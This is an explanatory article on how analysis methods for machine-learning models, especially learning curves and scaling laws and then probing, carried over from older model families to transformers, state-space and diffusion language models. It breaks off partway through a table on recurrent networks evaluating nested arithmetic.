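# Analysis methods that outlived the model families they were invented for

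## Methods, findings and model families

Analysis methods are repeatable procedures for finding out what a trained machine-learning model has learned. Each takes a model, and often some data, and returns a measurement. Statisticians and computer scientists devised several of these methods for linear regression, the small classifiers of the 1990s or recurrent neural networks. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which have billions of parameters and a quite different internal design. Other methods are still used only on the kind of model they were invented for.

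### Parameters, loss and activations

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes for beginners, Hanada (2026) gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, and the task is to find a good map from these numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The adjustable numbers in the map are the model's parameters, many of which are called weights.

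A small example shows how training sets a model's parameters. Suppose a taxi fare depends only on distance, and the model is fare = w × distance, with one parameter, w. The training set is the collection of examples that training uses to adjust the parameters, such as three rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres that cost £2, £4 and £6. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model fits those examples, commonly the average squared error. If w starts at 1, the model's fares are off by £1, £2 and £3, so the loss is (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.67.

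The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. At w = 1 it is about −9.33, which means that the loss falls as w rises. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, a single step takes w from 1 to about 1.93, and the loss drops from 4.67 to about 0.02. Language models go through essentially the same kind of update, repeated many times. Their loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next.

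A model could reach low loss on the training set by memorising its examples. Hanada therefore separates the training set from a test set, which is not used in training and shows how the model does on new data. In the taxi example, a fourth ride of 5 kilometres could be the test set.

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of intermediate steps. The numbers these steps produce for a given input are called activations. For example, a unit might add 0.5 times its first input to −1 times its second and replace any negative result with zero. Its activation is 1 for the inputs 4 and 1, and 0 for the inputs 2 and 3. Its parameters, 0.5 and −1, are the same in both cases. Some analysis methods work on parameters and others on activations.

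Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe any deep-learning system by four components: an architecture (the formula), data, a task (which fixes the loss) and a learning rule (the update above). They point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training. This requires access to the model, and an outsider who sees only its answers can record much less.

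### The model families

A model family is a class of models that share a basic architecture. For analysis, the useful facts about each family are what passes through its models and what they store.

A linear model computes one weighted sum of its input numbers and stores only the weights. Other classical classifiers also go from input to label in one short pass, but a decision tree stores threshold rules and a nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples.

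Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, pass a grid of numbers through layers of small filters. Each filter slides across the whole grid and produces a new grid, using the same stored weights at every position.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. It computes each new hidden state from the previous hidden state and the current input, as *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes. The hidden state is a fixed-length list of numbers, and it is all the network keeps of the text so far. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second memory, with learned gates that control what enters it, what stays and what leaves.

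In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small gating network sends each input to a few of the layer's subnetworks, or "experts". The model stores the weights of all the experts but computes with only the chosen ones. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) used as many as several thousand experts in a layer.

The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in June 2017, processes all positions of a text in parallel and connects them by attention. An attention layer compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's "value" vector the layer mixes in. A transformer that generates text from left to right has no running summary of the text, so it normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token, and this store grows as the text gets longer.

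State-space models such as *Mamba* (2023) return to the recurrent design, in which each token updates a fixed-size state. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes a version that multiplies the old state by an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1, then adds the current token's contribution.

Diffusion language models process a whole text at once with some positions masked, predict all the masked positions together, and can mask the least certain predictions again for another round. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports that LLaDA, the model from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), keeps no keys or values between rounds and reprocesses the full sequence each time.

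Mixture-of-experts layers are now familiar mainly as a component of transformers, but the sparse version came out five months before the transformer, and *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a 1991 paper on mixtures of experts. Some models belong to more than one family. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, describes Jamba, which combines attention blocks with Mamba layers. *DiffuMamba* (2025) puts a diffusion language model on a Mamba backbone, and the open model that O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced for Google in *DiffusionGemma* is both a diffusion model and a mixture of experts. If a method fails on such a hybrid, the experimenter still has to find out which component caused the failure.

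Most large language models are still autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026). The same paper, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, presents an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. The model's predecessor, LLaDA, had already matched LLaMA-3, an autoregressive model of the same size, across 15 standard tasks, according to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). The newer model families are therefore capable enough to be serious tests of old analysis methods.

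### Methods and findings

A finding is a claim about particular models, reached by applying a method. The two are easy to confuse because a well-known method is often famous for one finding. But a method can still be applied to a new model family even if the finding does not hold there.

Earlier work on autoregressive transformers found "induction heads", attention components that locate an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy the token that followed it. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small autoregressive and diffusion models of one to three layers. The comparison is unusually clean because the models shared an architecture and training recipe, apart from the objective and attention mask. Catruna and Radoi tested the models on sequences of 512 random tokens in which the second half repeats the first. They measured the gain in the log probability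 of the correct token compared with a sequence that has no repetition.

They then used mean ablation, which replaces the output of one attention head with its average over control inputs and records how far the score falls. The procedure came from work on autoregressive models and needed no new idea, but the findings were different. Every diffusion model they analysed this way had one dominant head for the token to the left of the mask and another for the token to the right. In the two-layer models, ablating either head lowered the score by roughly 2 points, from a starting value between 3.5 and 3.9. Later heads used both cues to copy the answer from earlier or later in the sequence. Two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 when the source came earlier and 4.07 when it came later, whereas an autoregressive model cannot look ahead.

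The method transferred unchanged, but the finding had to be revised for this family, from "transformers copy from earlier context" to "the model copies from either side". The evidence comes from very small attention-only models, so it does not show whether large diffusion models do the same.

Even within one family, it can be unclear what it would mean for a finding to carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, starts from the model instance, meaning one architecture with one set of initial parameters, trained on one dataset. A claim about a component in one instance might hold in another in any of five respects: the counterpart might perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Trott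 tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a suite of open language models, with nine random seeds for each size. The heads emerged at about the same time across the models, after some 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, so the finding replicated for timing. Their position varied much more, so it is doubtful that the finding replicated for location.

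The models behind a finding can also be withdrawn, while the prompt, data and metrics remain usable. Chen and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 catches most security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) but raises many false alarms. Their results rested on three model snapshots that OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown in 2026. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) first repeated the study with the same prompt, data and metrics, then tested other architectures to see whether the pattern was specific to GPT-4 or applied to language models more widely.

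Some findings do carry over to new model families, however. Simon and colleagues give examples, including convolutional and transformer image generators that turn the same input noise into nearly identical pictures. They also review evidence that different networks represent data in similar ways, though they caution that the similarity depends heavily on how it is measured. Each finding needs to be checked on the new family, even if the method that produced it still runs there.

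### What counts as outliving

A method has outlived its first model family when researchers apply the same defining measurement to a family that did not exist when the method first appeared. A later version that computes the same measurement faster still counts as the same method, but one that keeps the name and measures something else is a new method.

In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two groups. In April 2024, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose) applied it to the activations of Mamba, an architecture then four months old, to test whether they still contained the right answer to a question after fine-tuning had taught the model to give a wrong one. This use of Fisher's formula is an example of probing, which measures how well a simple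 classifier can predict some property from a network's activations. Fisher had no trained network to study, so probing is newer than his formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces probing's popularity to a series of papers that began in 2015. Even dated from then, probing is older than Mamba and so passes the test.

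A method can pass this test without showing much. Paulo and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which reads a provisional next-token prediction out of each intermediate layer, and it worked on Mamba. The tuned lens dates from March 2023 and was built for transformers. Mamba appeared that December, so the method technically outlived its family, but only by nine months. A pass also means less when the new family closely resembles an old one, as Mamba resembles earlier recurrent networks. And a pass shows only that the measurement still makes sense, not that its answer is right.

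Six methods with longer records serve as the cases, in order from the one that touches a model least to the one that needs most from it:

- learning curves, which plot error or loss against the amount of training data;
- probing;
- ablation, which removes or overwrites part of a network and measures the change in behaviour;
- causal intervention, which replaces activations in one run with activations from another;
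- curvature analysis, which measures how the loss bends around the trained parameters;
- influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less.

For each method, this section covers what it measures, what carried over unchanged to later model families, what researchers had to rebuild, and which findings did not carry over.

The answers cannot by themselves explain why these six methods lasted, because the list includes only survivors. Even if all six are simple to state, simplicity would not explain their survival if the methods that never moved were just as simple. The comparison has to include methods that stayed with one architecture, such as displays of attention weights, which became popular with the transformer and have no direct equivalent in a model without attention. In a related case, Barez and colleagues note that descriptions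 of circuits in terms of transformer components do not transfer directly to convolutional networks, even though circuit analysis began with convolutional networks. This second group is probably incomplete as well, since researchers have little reason to publish when an old method yields nothing on a new architecture.

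## Learning curves: from 1990s classifiers to language-model scaling laws

A learning curve shows how a model's error on new data falls as its training set grows. To draw one, an experimenter trains the same kind of model on sets of increasing size and measures each model's error on the same test set. The method needs only errors and dataset sizes, so it is easy to apply to different model families. Many researchers also use the name for a plot of loss against training steps in a single run. Viering and Loog's review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) calls that plot a training curve and keeps "learning curve" for error against the amount of data, as this section does.

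### The formula and its floor

Most of the curves below follow one formula or a close variant of it:

E(n) = E_floor + a·n^(−b)

In the formula E(n) = E_floor + a·n^(−b), E(n) is the error after training on n examples, and E_floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Some handwritten digits are illegible, for example, and a very simple classifier may misread others however many examples it gets. The coefficient a sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and the exponent b sets how fast that error shrinks. Four times as much data halves it if b is 1/2 and cuts it to a quarter if b is 1. The term n^(−b) is a power law, which forms a straight line with slope −b on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

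Suppose the floor is 0.02, the exponent is 1/2, and the error at 1,000 examples is 0.12. The removable part of the error is then 0.10. At 4,000 examples it halves to 0.05, so the error is 0.07. At 64,000 examples, 64 times the original number, the removable part shrinks by a factor of 8 to 0.0125, so the error is 0.0325.

An experimenter who has only the results at 1,000 and 4,000 and assumes there is no floor gets a different answer. The error fell from 0.12 to 0.07, a factor of about 0.58, when the data quadrupled. Going from 4,000 to 64,000 means quadrupling twice more, so the predicted error is 0.07 × 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.024, which is roughly a quarter too low. The fitted exponent is 0.39 instead of 0.5.

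A third measurement, at 16,000 examples, would only just reveal the floor. The true error there is 0.045, while the line without a floor predicts 0.041, and noise in the measurements could easily hide that difference.

### Choosing a classifier before training it in full

In the early 1990s, fully training a network to read handwritten digits could take weeks. Researchers could not train every candidate design on the whole database, so the natural shortcut was to train each one on a small subset and keep the best. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories pointed out that this can pick the wrong design because learning curves cross. In their illustration, the classifier that performs best at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice if the full database holds more than 15,000.

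Their alternative was to measure each candidate at several moderate sizes and extrapolate. To find the floor, they used the training error as well, meaning the error on the examples the model trained on. Test error comes down towards the floor as the data grows. Training error rises towards it, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cortes and colleagues assumed that both gaps shrink at the same rate:

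test error = E_floor + a·n^(−b)

training error = E_floor − a·n^(−b)

The test and training errors sum to twice the floor, and they differ by 2a·n^(−b), which plots as a straight line against n on logarithmic axes. If the test error is 0.25 and the training error is 0.15, the floor is 0.20, and more data can lower the test error by at most 0.05. Each training size therefore gives its own estimate of the floor, whereas estimating it from test errors alone would require at least three sizes.

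They first tried this on linear classifiers that separated the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Measurements on up to 2,560 examples predicted the errors at about 15,000 very well. They then compared LeNet, an early convolutional network, with a version that had additional feature maps (the grids of numbers that its filters produce). After 12,000 examples the new network was clearly on course to outperform LeNet, but the team wanted to know by how much before spending three weeks training on the full set of 60,000. From three measured points, they predicted an error less than half of LeNet's. The result of the full training agreed well with the prediction.

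Theorists at the time expected b to take a few simple values. For example, an estimate of a coin's bias after n flips is typically off by about 1/√n, so four times as many flips halve the error. That makes b 1/2 if the loss is proportional to the error, and 1 if it is proportional to the error's square. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that the same reasoning applies to virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters.

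*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) derives how a classifier's error falls with the number of training examples, n. When every label is correct, the error falls as 1/n if exactly one setting of the parameters is right, and as 1/n² if a whole region of settings is right. When some labels are wrong, the error of a deterministic classifier falls as 1/√n, while the error of a classifier with random outputs approaches a floor as 1/n. *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms* (Kabashima and Shinomoto, 1992) derives an exponent of 2/3 for an algorithm that directly minimises the number of errors.

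Some of these results explicitly covered every architecture. Amari's 1993 paper *A universal theorem on learning curves* proved that for any noise-free two-class machine, a measure of the remaining uncertainty falls as d/n, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, that is 0.01. The theorem holds d fixed as n grows, so it does not address what happens when both increase together, as they later did in language models.

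Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, used methods from physics and found that the learning curves of networks with smooth responses eventually follow a power law. Networks with abrupt responses can instead jump from poor to perfect performance on new data. Based on this line of theory, Cortes and colleagues expected the exponent b to lie between 1/2 and 1, and their measurements agreed. They also found that, across three tasks, b was smaller where the floor was higher, so harder problems were also slower to learn. The theory did not explain this pattern.

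### Deep networks and much smaller exponents

In 2017 Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They took leading models in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained them on subsets of each training set. Each subset was about twice the size of the one before, over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

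Hestness and colleagues searched again for the best model size at each amount of data, whereas the 1993 work had kept the same classifier as the data grew. They did this because a fixed network eventually runs out of capacity and its curve flattens. They found power laws in all four fields, but the exponents were well below 1/2.

| Task and measure | Exponent b | Extra data needed to halve the error |
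|---|---|---|
| Slowest of the standard cases in 1990s theory | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Image classification, wrong first guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Language modelling by character, loss | 0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
| Language modelling by word, loss | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times |

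The last column is 2^(1/b), which assumes that there is no floor. Language has a floor, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. As in the worked example, a fit that leaves out the floor gives too small an exponent, so some of the gap between theory and measurement may come from the fitting. The fitting does not explain the whole gap, because Hestness and colleagues included a constant term for translation models of fixed size and still got exponents of only 0.36 and 0.30.

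Architecture affected the exponent less than the task did. Two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, produced the same exponent for word prediction to within 1%. A different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, lowered the loss of the character models by about 5% but left the exponent almost unchanged. The power law did not hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image classifiers did no better than guessing, so their results could not be used to predict performance on larger sets.

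Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) applied the method to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The term "scaling law" covers fits like theirs, which relate the loss to model size and computation as well as data. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When no other factor limited performance, the loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent for data was in the range that Hestness and colleagues had found for recurrent language models, so within language modelling it stayed roughly the same across the two model families.

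Training a transformer takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. By their formula, someone with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three analyses put the floor back and gave model size and data a term each:

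loss = L_floor + a₁·N^(−b₁) + a₂·D^(−b₂)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% fewer tokens. The split is best when the gain from a slightly larger model cancels the harm from slightly less data, that is, when b₁·a₁·N^(−b₁) = b₂·a₂·D^(−b₂). If b₁ = b₂, N and D should grow in the same proportion. In general, the best N grows as compute raised to the power b₂/(b₁ + b₂).

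Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this power at 0.46. Their other two analyses, which estimated the best model size more directly from the training runs, gave 0.49 and 0.50. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much data.

They tested the prediction with one large run. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The fit predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on four times the data, would perform better for the same compute. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter compared with about one for Gopher. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

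Hoffmann and colleagues thought part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, whatever the length of the run. The learning rate normally falls towards zero by the end of training, and lowering it improves the loss, so the loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than the final loss of a run planned to end there. These measurements made training on less data look less effective than it was, which Hoffmann and colleagues said contributed to the advice to favour model size. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

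Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a smaller model on more data than this ratio implies.

Researchers still follow the 1993 procedure almost unchanged. They train on a small scale, fit a curve, extrapolate, and then decide how to use one expensive run. But the exponents of 1/2 and 1 did not hold for deep networks, and the recommended ratio of data to parameters changed between 2020 and 2022, even though both estimates came from transformers.

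### Why the exponent depends on the data

Hutter built the simplest model he could find that produces small exponents. Imagine a learner that has to label items drawn at random from an endless list. It memorises every item it sees together with its label, and it makes an error only when it meets an item for the first time. If item i turns up with probability pᵢ, the chance that it has not appeared in n draws is (1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected error is the chance that the next item is new:

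E(n) = Σ pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^n

An item with a probability of 1% still has a 37% chance of being new after 100 draws.

The shape of the curve now depends on how common each item is. If there are m equally likely items, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). In natural text, a few words are very common and many are rare. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and in the model it means pᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+s)) for some s > 0.

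After n draws the learner has probably met every item with a probability above about 1/n, which covers roughly the first n^(1/(1+s)) items. The error is the total probability of all the rest, and this works out as a power law:

E(n) ≈ constant × n^(−b), with b = s/(1 + s)

If s is 1, b is 1/2. If s is 0.1, b is about 0.09, which is close to the figures for language models. Any exponent between 0 and 1 is possible with the right value of s.

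This also suggests why the theory of the 1990s missed the small exponents. It assumed a fixed number of parameters, so eventually only fine adjustments would be left to learn. Hutter conjectures that exponents below 1/2 require data of unlimited complexity, in which there is always more to learn. But his learner only memorises, and cannot apply what it knows about one word to a similar one, as a neural network can. His result proves that the data alone can produce small exponents, but not that this is what happens in a transformer.

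*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) arrives at the same formula from a different tradition, which includes studies of telegraphy learners and aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright observed that the labour needed per aircraft fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of total output, which is a power law. Novikov argues that the shape of such a curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur and reveals little about the learner. He identifies three separate mechanisms that produce this shape. If he is right, the method works across model families partly because it reveals so little about their internals.

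### Curves with other shapes

Viering and Loog list 14 formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves, including exponentials, logarithms and several four-parameter forms. Power laws with a floor do well in many comparisons, including studies of decision trees, logistic regression and machine translation. But in one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential with a floor fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in only 13. That study measured how well the formulas matched the points they had been fitted to, so it gives no direct evidence of how well they extrapolate. In another study, small neural networks followed exponentials when the inputs were binary and power laws when they were continuous.

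Viering and Loog report a proof by Bousquet and colleagues that, when some available model can solve a problem perfectly, the best possible learner's learning curve is exponential, a power law, or arbitrarily slow.

Average error can rise as a training set grows, for instance near the point where the number of examples matches the number of parameters. This peak is related to the one in test error known as double descent. Curves for different methods also cross in practice, as Cortes and colleagues had warned. In one comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, and the trees, the more complex method, did better on the larger sets.

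Viering and Loog were unconvinced by the evidence from deep learning. Neither Hestness and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues had tested the power law against rival formulas, and the straight lines appeared only after careful tuning at each size. Viering and Loog concluded that the power law was no more than a good candidate, and recommended a stricter test that fits the formula to some points on the curve and checks it against others.

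### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

Recent work often includes that test. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy, which users care about more than loss. It uses runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was below 3 percentage points, slightly lower than that of a rival formula that allows the curve to bend. The fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, for much the same reason that Hestness and colleagues warned about very small datasets.

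*RoboJEPA* (2026) applies the procedure to models that predict what a robot's surroundings will do next. It fits several competing formulas to models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters and tests each formula on models of 4 and 8 billion. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a single formula for a wide range of curves. One of these curves plots error on a mathematics test against the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning about a question. The formula and the extrapolation are familiar, but the model is not trained further as the number of tokens grows, so this is a new measurement by the standard set earlier.

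Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, required larger changes. Developers now use it to improve the reasoning of language models after they have learned from text. The usual measure is the share of problems a model solves, which starts at some level and cannot exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fitted this more reliably than a power law. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have kept up to date, gives the formula, which rests on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments:

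R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. If a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, it reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

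When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve's distance from its ceiling is approximately (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B, a power law with exponent B. Late in training, the curve therefore has the same form as the 1993 formula, except that it rises toward a ceiling instead of falling toward a floor. The researchers found the same shape when they moved from an ordinary transformer to a mixture of experts, which matched the smaller ordinary model with a sixth of the compute.

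In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, then checked how well the fits predicted performance later in training. The forecasts' reliability varied with the mix of training problems and the field in which they tested the model.

In the most complete test so far, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They applied a method refined on transformers to older types of network, a convolutional one for Starpilot and one built around an LSTM for Craftax.

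The first obstacle was that game scores do not follow a smooth curve, because they can jump when an agent discovers a new source of points. Zheng and colleagues measured performance with Elo ratings, as in chess, instead of raw scores. They ran all the agents on the same held-out levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. Each tenfold increase in compute then added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead that large wins nearly 80% of the time.

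They fitted their scaling laws on runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations and tested them on runs ten times as large. The best model size, measured as operations per video frame, grew as compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, a little below the 0.46 to 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues had found for language models. The predicted best size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax. The Starpilot error had little effect on performance, because models near the best size perform almost equally well. The forecast ratings were off by 41 and 45 points, which shifts the expected win rate by about 6 percentage points.

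At 100 times the fitted range, the researchers could run only one configuration per game. Both forecasts were about 80 rating points too high, so an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time. The Craftax agent still set a record for the game, scoring 54.0% against a previous best of 20.6%, though it trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier agent on 4 billion.

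Craftax also produced a reversal that no smooth law would predict. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at three times as many, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the game itself is the cause. Agents first learn to fight enemies, then stop fighting as they learn to reach the dungeon, where the rewards are greater. A network that replaces one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model, which sees more frames for the same compute, moves ahead. For this reason they left the smallest budget out of the Craftax fit, and they doubt that every game has a scaling law.

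## Probing: reading hidden states with a simple classifier

Unlike plotting a learning curve, probing requires reading a model's activations. The experimenter trains a small classifier, called a probe, on them. If the probe can tell whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject, the activations carry that information in some form, even though nobody trained the network to report it.

### The procedure

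To find out whether a language model's activations carry the number of the subject, an experimenter would:

1. choose the property and its possible values, here singular and plural;
2. run the trained model on a few thousand sentences and save the activations at one chosen place, such as the tenth layer at the verb, without changing the model's parameters;
3. label each saved activation with the correct value, taken from an annotated text or worked out by a rule;
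4. fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation;
5. test the classifier on sentences that played no part in the fitting.

For a property with two values, the usual probe is

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The sigmoid function maps the total, w · h + b, to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability of "plural". With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. The activation (0.5, 1) gives a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe would label the first sentence plural and the second singular. For a property with more values, the formula becomes p = softmax(W·h + b), where W has one row of weights per value and softmax turns the totals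 into probabilities that add up to 1.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare linear probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without affecting the model. They also point out that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Researchers still use the procedure in this form. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters while the models wrote out their reasoning on 25 kinds of task. They called an activation "recovering" if copying it into a run where the same model had to answer immediately produced the right answer. They trained the probe to predict this label from the activation alone. Activations from a single chain of reasoning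 are very similar, so Mehrafarin and Konstas split the data by question and never tested a probe on a chain it had seen in training.

Only 17% of the activations from one model were labelled "recovering", so a probe that never predicted that label would have been 83% accurate. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore reported the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Their probes averaged 0.84 on one model and 0.80 on the other.

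### Word vectors, sentence vectors and image classifiers

*What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), one of the first probing studies, examined word embeddings rather than the layers of a network. Word embeddings are fixed lists of numbers, or vectors, that an algorithm derives from the contexts in which each word appears. Köhn tested embeddings from six such algorithms in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish, by training linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, gender, case, number or tense from its vector alone.

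The study also set a lower and an upper limit for the results. The lower limit was the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. The upper limit was the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent class. No classifier can do better than that, because a word such as "put" has the same vector in the present and the past tense. The better embeddings came close to the upper limit on every task. With skip-gram vectors, the classifier got the part of speech right 94.4% of the time.

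In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) studied how much information about a sentence a single vector retains. They compared the hidden state of an LSTM trained to compress and reproduce sentences with a plain average of each sentence's word vectors. Using 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, they tested whether probes could predict a sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first.

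A simple classifier predicted which of eight length bands a sentence fell into from the LSTM's vectors, with 82% to 87% accuracy when the vectors had enough dimensions. Always guessing the most common band would be right 20% of the time. With vectors from the largest LSTM, the classifier got word order right in 91% of cases.

The averaged word vectors let the probe identify sentence length 45% to 65% of the time, apparently because an average over more words tends to lie closer to zero. The probe put two words in the right order in 70% of cases, although an average is the same whatever the order of the words. But in this test it was also given the vectors of the two words, and in natural English some words tend to come before others. Adi and colleagues suspected that much of the 70% came from this regularity, which would mean that the probe had partly learned English word order instead of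 reading it from the average.

Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive layers of image classifiers to predict what the picture showed. In ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth.

Each layer computes its output only from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio explain that the later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Similarly, the raw bytes of an image file contain all the information about a lion in the photograph, but a person needs to see the picture to recognize the lion in time to react. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, and a low score does not prove that the information is absent.

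### Nested arithmetic in a recurrent network

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to find out which procedure a network was following. This is a more ambitious goal than detecting a property of the input.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a relative of the LSTM, to evaluate arithmetic expressions made of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. Each network had a hidden state of 15 numbers and read an expression one symbol at a time. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions contained up to nine. Most of the GRUs handled lengths that were not in their training data,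 though their errors grew slowly with length, and the team chose the best GRU for analysis.

A person can work out (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right in two ways. With the recursive strategy, they finish each bracket separately, setting aside the unfinished result outside it. With the cumulative strategy, they keep one running total and add or subtract each number as they reach it.

| Number just read | Recursive: value inside the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
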